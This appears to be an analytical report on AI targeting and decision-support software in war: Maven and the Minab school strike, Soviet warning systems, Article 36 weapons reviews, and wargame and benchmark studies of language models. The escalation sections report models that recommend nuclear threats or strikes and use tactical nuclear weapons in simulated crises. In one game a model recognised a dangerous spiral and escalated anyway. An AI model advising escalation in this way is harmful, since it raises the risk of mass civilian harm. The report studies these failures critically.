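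Early Maven models were also very inaccurate. According to Manson's book, they detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. It isn't clear whether these figures apply to Somalia, where the models may have done better because of their training. If they were nearly as bad there, analysts may have learned to ignore them, in which case Maven would explain little of the increase.

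Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, and doesn't claim that the software caused the deaths. But a modest reduction wouldn't have been visible in these data. If Maven had prevented ten deaths while looser rules caused forty, the total would still have risen.

Better records would make such studies possible. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets of recent strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command that launched the strikes has no record of which ones used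 the software, nobody can compare those with the rest.

### Does faster software leave more time to think?

Defenders of MSS argue that gathering data faster leaves people more time for judgement. Cukor estimated that analysis used to take only 3 per cent of staff time, which is less than two minutes of an hour's work on a target. If software did all the collecting, the same person could handle ten targets in an hour and still spend six minutes analysing each one, more than three times as long as before. Each person could handle about 33 times as many targets before the analysis time per target fell below its old level.

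By this arithmetic, judgement could improve even if strikes increased tenfold. This supports the defenders' case, but only if the headquarters keeps its staff. If it handles the same number of targets with a hundredth of the people, as the comparison between Scarlet Dragon and the Iraq war implied, the total time for each target falls to a third of what analysis alone used to take.

Collecting data by hand also gave people a chance to notice contradictions, and someone might have found the 2019 note about the school that way. But more data fusion might also have prevented the Minab strike, provided that the software highlighted the contradiction. The note was in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, and software that joined the two could have shown it to an analyst.

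TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so. CSIS, which doesn't sell the software, also thinks MSS can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but it doesn't measure either.

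Critics made the opposite case at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Approving a target takes a few seconds at any speed of operations, but authenticating it means finding evidence that the software didn't supply, which is often slow. A faster system makes approval easier but doesn't necessarily help with authentication.

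The critics' reply is strongest when commanders use the time they save to attack more targets, as US forces seem to have done on the first day in Iran, but it is weaker as an argument against the technology itself. An article in Lawfare argues that AI lets bad data cause harm at "unprecedented speed and scale", but that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment.

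Since the strike on the school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to MSS. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Staff also review planned targets more thoroughly. MSS still can't correct the official databases it draws on.

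These changes may prevent another Minab, but they also give analysts a better reason to trust a file without a warning. Before the strike, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. Now that it sometimes does, they need to know how often it misses an outdated file.

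## Can warning and planning tools make escalation more likely?

The strike on the school at Minab happened in a war that had already been ordered. In a crisis between states, faulty software output could also affect whether a war starts or how far it spreads. Escalation means an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, such as a move from threats to air strikes or from conventional to nuclear weapons.

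Software could contribute to escalation in three ways. A warning tool could wrongly flag an opponent's routine activity as preparation to attack. Automated supply or force movements could look like such preparation to the opponent. A planning tool could favour forceful options over patient ones. A Cold War warning system is a disputed example of the first risk, and researchers have tested whether language models favour force in simulated crises. The danger from supply movements is mostly inferred.

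### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

In 1981 the Soviet Union began RYAN, which the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. Named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", RYAN used computers and human agents to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. The KGB, the Soviet security service, worked on it with East Germany's Stasi until 1989, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

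A KGB general explained the plan to the East Germans in August 1984, and their foreign intelligence chief summarised it for his superiors (Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). Officers stationed abroad would watch politics, the military, the economy, civil defence and intelligence services, and report every month, or immediately if they saw something urgent. In Moscow, two people on each shift would monitor the indicators around the clock, while analysts judged whether events amounted to a crisis. A commission under the KGB's chairman oversaw the work. The country's leaders would presumably decide whether to put their forces on alert.

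Each of these people could have stopped a false alarm, but the officers abroad were not well placed to do so. They received tasks based on the list of indicators but not the list itself, so they may not have known how much Moscow would infer from a report.

Several indicators appearing together can also make an attack seem more likely than it is. In an invented example, the chance of an attack this month is 1 in 10,000, and each of ten indicators is twice as likely to appear before an attack as in an ordinary month. If the indicators are independent, seeing all ten multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,024 and raises the chance to about 9 per cent. But if a single military exercise caused all ten, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the chance is only about 0.02 per cent. A program that adds up weighted indicators will count that evidence ten times unless someone has specified which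 indicators share a cause. The KGB general raised a similar worry when he warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators.

### Did RYAN bring the world close to war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Many historians believe that Soviet officials suspected it was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Software may have contributed to their alarm. A declassified report by a US advisory board found that the Soviets had been "highly dependent on a computer model" with more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

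In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) rejects this account. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, Miles argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Pact's officials watched the exercise fairly calmly. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. American documents may show that officials in Washington believed there had been a near miss, but Miles points out that those officials could have been wrong.

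The Stasi note supports Miles's account of how far RYAN had developed. The KGB created its dedicated unit only in July 1984, eight months after the exercise, and the general was still explaining how to keep computer projects from failing. The KGB could still have had a cruder computer model in 1983, and a crude model can frighten people too. But Soviet leaders set up RYAN because they already feared an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the system added to their fear. RYAN is better evidence of how a warning system could increase such fears than of how close one came to causing a war.

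A different Soviet warning system did produce a serious false alarm that autumn. On September 26, 1983, satellite sensors mistook sunlight on high clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. His check worked because he looked for evidence from sources other than the satellites.

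### When supply movements look like mobilisation

A military can set off the other side's warning system without intending to. Suppose a supply forecast shows a border brigade running short of fuel and ammunition within a week. The software recommends moving stocks forward, and a logistics officer approves the convoys. The opponent's satellites photograph the convoys, and its warning tool adds them to a list of suspicious activity. The opponent's analysts brief their leaders, who put their forces on alert. The first army's warning tool then records the alert. Each government now has more reason to fear an attack, though neither has decided to launch one.

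Several people could interrupt this sequence. The logistics officer could ask the operations staff whether the convoys can wait, diplomats could announce the movement in advance, and the opponent's analysts could look for a harmless explanation. The officer is the weakest check, because an officer responsible for keeping a brigade supplied has little reason to think about how a convoy looks to the opponent. Software that dispatches routine supplies by itself removes even that check.

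There seems to be no public case of AI-ordered supplies alarming an opponent. But intelligence services watch support work as well as missiles and bombers. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covered civil defence and the activities of intelligence services, and the KGB also tasked its officers abroad with watching the economy. Automation could make alarm more likely by moving supplies to many units at once, which looks more like mobilisation than a few separate deliveries do.

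### Do planning tools favour force?

Planners, lawyers and the commander review the courses of action that a planning tool recommends, and political leaders decide on the gravest options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a tool may recommend escalation because it optimises for a tactical result and gives too little weight to the political consequences. For example, destroying a radar might score well because it makes a raid safer. But if the radar also warns the opponent of nuclear attack, its loss could convince them that one is coming. A planner reviewing the recommendation might know this even if the tool's score doesn't include it.

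Most of the evidence on how language models treat such choices comes from games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that later work has built on. In each run, one model played eight fictional nations interacting over 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation, most of them even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

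Drinkall adapted this design in 2025 to study targeting, with six nations and 30 actions. Models differed in how often they attacked civilian sites. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or they may have been responding to a worsening war.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the simulation randomly made a leader's action more extreme than the model had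 chosen. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This could matter for staff work, because military orders usually contain deadlines. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

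The rules of the game also rewarded force, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model may therefore have escalated because doing so helped it win, not because it tends to escalate in general. A real planning tool could have the same problem if its scoring rule rewards ground taken and ignores what the opponent might do next.

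The models sometimes identified the danger. In one game, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated anyway.

### A head of state and a staff adviser

When a model plays a head of state in a wargame, its choices take effect immediately, with no staff to reject them. The other side, usually another model, then responds, so one aggressive move can lead to a series of them. A planning tool gives text to people who can ignore it, and who may ask it only how to carry out a decision that political leaders have already made.

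Results from the games therefore apply to a staff tool mainly to the extent that its users don't check its output. Rivera and colleagues considered advice the safer use, but they warned that people might come to approve it without checking. An aggressive choice is also easy to see in a game, whereas a staff tool's bias toward force may show up only as an option missing from its advice.

Two studies from August 2026 tested models as advisers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

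The models' answers also varied when a question was repeated. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

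The country being advised mattered more than the added wording. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But if analysts asked a model to predict what North Korea would do, the same tendency could make a warning more alarming.

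*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a harsher test, in which nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against an opponent that had none and could not retaliate. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs under every condition. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch only when its side was losing, and then in 90 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs when its side was already winning, but in none when the prompt was in Japanese.

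GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader in a crisis of up to 40 turns | Tactical weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader facing a time limit | Tactical weapons in every game |
| Touchent | Adviser told to win against a defenceless opponent | Launch recommended in every English run |
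| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing one of five responses | Recommended in under 2% of escalation answers |

The percentages measure different things, but no single figure could describe how escalatory this model is. The goal, the deadline and the list of options seem to matter at least as much as the model. A test of a planning tool would therefore need the same instructions and scoring rules that staff use with it.

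### Comparisons with people, and signs of restraint

Showing that software makes escalation more likely also requires comparing it with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three versions of ChatGPT simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9.

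All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. The models' simulated teams behaved much the same whether the players were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

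Other researchers think users can reduce escalation fairly easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

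The results show that some escalation in these games comes from careless setup. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, ten times per setting, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. A commander who finds the cautious version less useful might remove the instruction. Instructions can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American personnel, which may have influenced the model's choices more.

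### What a promise of human control leaves out

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar, all except North Korea and Israel.

A government's promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not cover the information behind the decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning. Software has estimated a 95 per cent chance that the attack is real, drafted three possible responses and predicted how the enemy would react to each. If the president orders a nuclear strike, a human has made the decision and the government has kept its promise. But the decision depended heavily on the software if the president would have waited at an estimate of 5 per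 cent.

The promises also apply only to nuclear weapons. Before a crisis reaches nuclear use, states might move troops, blockade a port or bomb an air base, and AI could help plan all of these steps. The US–Chinese statement would not cover the convoys in the earlier example either.

The narrow wording still has some value because it rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which is the simplest danger to describe and probably the easiest to agree on. A promise to keep software out of nuclear warning altogether would be unrealistic, since satellites and radars produce far more data than people can interpret unaided.

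### How better tools could prevent a war

Leaders misjudged their opponents long before there were computers, often because they had too little information or too few options. A reliable warning system could reassure them. Suppose, as before, that the chance of an attack this month is 1 in 10,000. A system that detects 99 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet months will usually report nothing, and when it does, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about one in a million. Leaders who trust the system then have less reason to strike first out of fear. Even after an alarm, the chance of an attack would be only about 1 per cent, so leaders who understood the figures would look for more evidence, as Petrov did.

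Watching for signs of an attack works only if the attacker can't hide its preparations. The KGB general told the Stasi that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might produce few of the expected signs. The opponent may also change its routine once it learns what the system tracks.

Planning tools could help by suggesting options that a tired staff has missed, such as a delay, a private message or a limited show of force. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they let models reject the listed choices in a small sample of questions. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers, often proposing a mixture such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Some of these proposals were more restrained than the models' usual answers, and a smaller number were more forceful. A tool that lists several such compromises might make escalation less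 likely even if its users follow it too readily.

None of these experiments compared the decisions of human officers who had a model's advice with those of officers who did not. Such a test would come much closer to measuring the effect of a staff tool than a game between models does.

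## Why do legal reviews of weapons often miss these tools?

Most states are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually call this a weapons review, but that name leaves out means and methods, the categories that most targeting software would fall under if Article 36 covers it at all.

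### Who must review, and who does

More than 170 states have joined the protocol. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 article according to which fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, and concludes that many of the others probably do not meet their obligation. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Article 36 prescribes no procedure. A government can set up a standing committee, but it can also assign reviews to a single official or to a commander with a legal adviser, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice either of the latter two.

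SIPRI (2017) likewise knew of very few states with a formal mechanism. To encourage others, it published a compendium of the procedures in nine countries, based on the governments' own answers to a questionnaire. The countries are the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six in continental Europe, including Germany and the Netherlands.

The United States and Israel, the two best-documented users of AI targeting software, have not joined the protocol. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and says that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, which would bind it even without a treaty. It is less clear whether Israel conducts reviews. Buchan counts it among the countries that do, and quotes its statement to a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state fights with lawful means. But according to the legal magazine JUSTICE,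 the United States, "unlike Israel", has used review procedures. Israel's 2016 statement did not describe any review, so it doesn't settle the question.

Both countries have joined the Geneva Conventions themselves, which oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law (IHL). The ICRC argues that this also requires them to review new weapons. Buchan agrees in part. He thinks states must review weapons, means and methods before fielding them, but only for compliance with IHL. Reviews under Article 36 start earlier, when a state first studies the equipment, and cover every rule of international law that binds the state.

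### Weapon, weapon system, means and method

The protocol doesn't define any of its three terms. "Weapon" is the easiest to define, since most lawyers accept that it means an instrument for carrying out attacks, and the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary.

States also review weapon systems, which include more than the part that explodes. A component belongs to the system if it forms an "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that a targeting sensor bought and installed as part of a missile system needs review along with the missile. Buchan applies the same test to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor. He treats all of Iron Dome as one weapon system because the process runs from identification to interception without a break.

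Lawyers used to treat "means of warfare" as roughly a synonym for weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, proposed a wider definition that many now use. It covers items of equipment that are not weapons but have "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force to which they belong". Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives the example of a mine-clearing vehicle, which injures nobody but lets troops advance.

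A method of warfare is the way a force uses a weapon or means. The term covers general practices, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones, but not the tactics of individual soldiers. An army's standing practice of bombing people when a phone tracker shows they are at home might therefore be a method, but one officer's habit of trusting the tracker would not.

### The argument for reviewing targeting software

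The case for including AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) used in targeting has four premises:

1. Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons.
2. Equipment can be a means of warfare without injuring anyone, if it directly affects what a force can attack.
3. Software that finds, ranks or tracks targets has this effect.
4. The effect is still direct when a person makes a decision between the software's output and the attack.

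The first premise comes directly from the treaty. The second depends on McClelland's definition, which is influential but still one expert's proposal. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, "is up for debate". The third is hard to deny for Gospel, since the Israeli military itself advertised how fast the system produced targets. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

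Klonowska supports reviewing these tools by citing a precedent from cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to such operations, concludes that states should review cyber means of warfare, and many now do. Malicious code can cause damage through a long chain of effects, so reviewers already look beyond the step that directly causes the damage. Passive spying remains outside these reviews. For Klonowska, software needs review once it interprets or filters information for someone who will act on it, rather than merely displaying it. On this view, software that recognises targets in a camera feed needs review, but the feed itself does not.

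Her chapter, *Article 36* (2022), proposes reviewing only items that meet all four of its criteria. An item must pose a challenge to applying humanitarian law, be integral to military decision-making, significantly affect operations and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. The first criterion is slightly circular, because part of a review's purpose is to find out whether a tool poses a legal challenge. In practice, applying that criterion would require a short preliminary review.

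The ICRC relies less on the definition of means. In its 2025 submission to the UN, it says that states must review an AI-DSS that is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For all other AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it asks states to consider reviews at least as good practice. The boundary between duty and good practice is unclear, though, because the main text says only that states "should" review decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons, while the annex says "must" for what seem to be largely the same tools. The ICRC's reading is influential but doesn't bind states.

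Buchan applies the argument to Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. He concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces and structures, even though people make the final targeting decisions.

### Three replies

One argument for leaving these tools out of review is that they only advise, and the person who orders the attack is responsible for it. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as the difference between informing a legal assessment and executing one, and consider it unclear how far Article 36 reaches into decision support. But a human decision can't be enough to exempt equipment from review. States review rifles even though a person pulls the trigger, and a person also decides whether to attack after a mine-clearing vehicle has opened the road.

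A laboratory can measure what a bullet does to a body, but the effect of a ranked list depends on who reads it and how much time they have. The ICRC sensibly wants reviewers to consider how users behave, including their automation bias. To do that, a lawyer would need evidence from trials with real users, which is harder to get than a ballistics report.

Another objection is that almost everything an army owns affects its offensive capability, including weather forecasts and email, so reviewing every staff tool would be unworkable. Suppose a defence ministry has 200 AI tools and updates each of them monthly. Reviewing every update would take 2,400 reviews a year. If only 20 of the tools contribute to targeting, and one update in twelve changes what a tool does, the number falls to 20. The objection is therefore much weaker against what Klonowska proposes than against reviewing everything.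 But someone who understands both the software and the law would still have to check 240 updates a year to find the 20 that need review.

The most serious reply is that other law already governs the use of these tools. Commanders must verify their targets and take precautions to spare civilians, whatever software they use. The traditional weapons review deliberately leaves these duties to them, as Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explains in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The reviewer establishes only whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Even a poor targeting tool might pass that test, since a careful officer could use it lawfully by checking everything it produced.

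Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept much of this. They think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal review, and that the problem lies in how the army used them. Reviews examine a tool's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse, so the result would depend on the use the reviewer had in mind. The Israeli military's rules require an analyst to examine each of Lavender's suggestions independently. A reviewer who took this as the expected use might well approve the system. If the intelligence officers are right that the army approved checks of about 20 seconds, those brief checks were the expected use, and the reviewer should have reached a different conclusion.

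Precautions also depend on knowledge that a commander may not have. An officer looking at a name on a screen cannot find out whom the developers counted as militants in the training data, or how often the system is wrong about people with low scores. A reviewer can ask for the test results and use them to set conditions of use. For Where's Daddy?, Buchan wants reviewers to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before any attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present. When a system monitors a whole population, he also wants reviewers to consider privacy under human rights law, which the rules on precautions do not cover.

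A review might still fail to answer the most important questions. Developers can't always explain why a neural network produces a particular result, so good test scores may be partly due to luck. A model may also behave differently in a city unlike those in its training data. Buchan suggests that in such cases reviewers may have to restrict the system to predictable surroundings or refuse to approve it.

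### Where four tools fall

Suppose a state that has joined the protocol uses four of the kinds of software described so far.

| Tool | Part of a weapon system? | Means of warfare? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | No | No | Shows the ground, not what to attack |
| Maintenance forecast | No | Probably not | Affects attacks only through repairs and schedules |
| Gospel | No | Yes | Suggests what to attack |
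| Maven Smart System (MSS) | Probably not | Yes, when used for targeting | Displays targets and proposes weapons |

Buchan excludes software that maps the battlefield or helps aircraft and ships navigate. This is reasonable for a map of hills and roads, but Ukraine's Delta also shows enemy positions, and commanders use it to decide where to attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in a 2017 SIPRI study that even a surveillance system needs review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Delta would need review under that test, even though it is also a map. If a missile steered by matching the ground below to a stored map, the map would be an integral element of a weapon.

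The maintenance forecast is the hardest to classify. It clearly affects offensive capability, because a force with more working aircraft can attack more targets. It is harder to say whether that effect is "direct", since a spanner also keeps aircraft flying and nobody wants lawyers to review spanners. An ordinary forecast would also fail Klonowska's criteria, because it raises no particular problem under humanitarian law. If a planning tool uses the forecast to rank possible strikes, the planning tool probably becomes a means of warfare, but it is much less clear whether the forecast does too. Blanchard and Bruun single out software components as especially uncertain.

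Gospel easily meets McClelland's definition. Unlike in Iron Dome, analysts and officers come between its suggestions and any bomb, so it isn't part of a weapon system. Israel hasn't joined the protocol and has no treaty duty to review Gospel, but a country that had joined and bought the same software would have to review it.

MSS does more than Gospel, since an officer can use it to choose an aircraft and order a strike on one screen. It is still probably not an integral element of any weapon, because the aircraft could fly the mission if the order came by radio. If a future version sent targets straight to a launcher that fired without waiting for a person, the software would be an integral element of that weapon.

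Warning systems used in a crisis may fall outside weapons reviews. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano write that these reviews do not cover cyber tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. If the same applies to other software, a tool that estimates whether an opponent is about to attack would need no review, even though its mistakes could help start a war.

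### American reviews stop at weapon systems

Whether a tool is a weapon system or a means of warfare matters little in a country that reviews both. US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so in the United States the distinction may determine whether anyone reviews the tool at all. A 1979 Army regulation, since replaced, limited weapon systems even further, to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would plainly have excluded software that ranks aircraft.

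The Pentagon can therefore expand MSS to more than 100,000 users without triggering a weapons review, unless officials decide that MSS is part of a weapon system. This doesn't break any rule that the United States accepts. Nothing prevents military lawyers from examining MSS in some other way, and they may have done so.

The American practice affects countries that buy the software. A state that has joined the protocol, as nearly all NATO members have, must review what it acquires and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's review. If MSS is a means of warfare, each of these members should review it before its own forces use it for targeting, and they can't assume that the Pentagon has already reviewed it. NATO's announcements of the purchase and the security clearance don't mention such a review.

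### When does an old tool become new?

Article 36 applies only to "new" equipment. Buchan counts existing equipment as new when it undergoes a material change. A state must therefore review software again if it was built to defend the country's own networks and gains the ability to attack the enemy's, but it doesn't need to review a drone again because engineers made it lighter to save fuel. Vestner and Borgesano use a similar distinction from the Tallinn Manual, between significant changes and minor ones that don't alter operational effects, and concede that the boundary is hard to define. The United Kingdom's published policy is stricter and requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

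Frequent updates can hide a material change. Suppose software that labels vehicles gains map coordinates in one release, a list of nearby aircraft in the next, a ranking of those aircraft in the third, and a button that sends the order in the fourth. A lawyer who compares each release only with the one before might reasonably call every change minor, even though together they produce a different tool. Comparing each release with the last reviewed version would remove much of this problem, but software that started in the back office has usually never had a review.

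Some important changes also involve no new code. Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days, so the program worked as before but marked people on weaker evidence. The ICRC's wording covers modifications that alter a system's "function or effects", so this change should lead to an updated review. A test that looks only at functions might not require one.

Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war AI decision-support systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), describes military AI as an ongoing experiment in which people modify, retrain and fine-tune models. She argues that the promise of gradual improvement can obscure a system's inherent shortcomings. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw may hear that the next version will fix it. That version may then count as a minor update.

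The rules cover software that starts with a harmless purpose. Buchan gives the example of police surveillance software, which a state must review as soon as it determines that the software has a military use. In function creep, nobody makes that determination, so nothing triggers the review.

Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven as a case of what they call "intention creep", and argue that its move from analysing video to targeting should trigger a new review. The change was as large as they suggest, but there may have been no earlier weapons review to revisit, because US policy probably would not have required one for software that drew boxes on drone footage.

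### Reviewing one item at a time

A legal review normally examines one piece of equipment, but a decision to attack may depend on several connected ones. Suppose one program identifies a person, another finds their phone and a third estimates who else is in the building. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. Reviewers who examined each program separately would see its 5 per cent error rate but miss the higher combined rate that an officer relying on all three would face.

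The strike on the school in Minab shows how legal reviews can miss a fault in the data a tool uses. MSS apparently repeated an outdated label from an intelligence database. Few lawyers would call such a database a means of warfare, so no weapons review would have covered its records. A review of MSS itself could have approved the software on the reasonable assumption that these official records were sound.

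The "integral element" test works for a sensor bolted to a missile, but less well for a data platform that serves hundreds of weapons and isn't integral to any of them. Treating the whole system as a method of warfare seems more promising. According to Buchan, Klonowska ultimately concluded that decision support systems amount at least to methods, which is what matters. Reviewers could then examine how the force turns data into strikes, including the databases and the time allowed for checking. But Article 36 covers a method only if it is new, so someone would still have to notice that the force had begun to fight in a new way.

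### Secret results

Governments usually keep their reviews secret for national security reasons. Buchan thinks these reasons are legitimate, but notes that secrecy makes the reviews uneven in rigour and raises doubts about whether states carry them out at all. Nobody outside the Israeli government can tell whether Gospel passed a review, failed one or never had one.

A secret review can protect civilians if it leads a commander to change how the force uses a tool. But secrecy makes it hard for other countries to learn from good reviews and for the public to discover bad ones. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and work out best practices together. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed good practices that included legal reviews. Both proposals were about procedures, so neither would reveal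 the result of any particular review.

### One review or a lifetime of them?

Because AI systems change often, some lawyers want reviews to continue for as long as a system is in service. Buchan disagrees, because Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons. If existing equipment becomes new only when it changes materially, he argues, the article doesn't require continuous review. His reading also fits the treaty's list of stages, which runs from study to adoption and doesn't mention later use.

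Australia has chosen the broader approach for autonomous weapons. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) argued that the traditional method was not enough for such weapons and that lawyers needed to take part earlier, while engineers were still studying and developing them. The 2024 revision of the Australian Defence Force's guide to legal reviews extends reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life.

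Copeland, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes a legal review of a weapon as having three stages. First, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. Then, before anyone uses the weapon in war, they decide whether it is lawful. Finally, they monitor whether it remains lawful in service.

The guide adds a "functional review" of the software. Reviewers identify which rules of humanitarian law govern a targeting function, such as telling soldiers from civilians, and what standard the software has to meet. They test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, then decide how much human control it needs. The software may be lawful in one setting but not in another. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that Australia would try out this step over the next 12 to 24 months.

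Buchan and the Australians disagree less than they seem to. A state can monitor a system without repeating the whole legal review every week, and if it doesn't monitor the system, it is hard to know whether a material change has happened. Buchan himself warns that a system that keeps learning may start to behave in untested ways. His reading of the treaty may well be correct, but a state that follows it still needs some way to tell when the next review is due.

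The functional review would suit decision-support tools well, though the Australian guide describes it mainly for autonomous weapons. For example, testing a detection model both on an army base and in a city would show where its alerts are mostly false before officers used it in a war.

### Does any state review decision support?

No state seems to have said in published guidance that it reviews AI decision support systems as a class. In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun wrote that states and experts had not yet addressed the question systematically. Some governments may still review such tools in secret.

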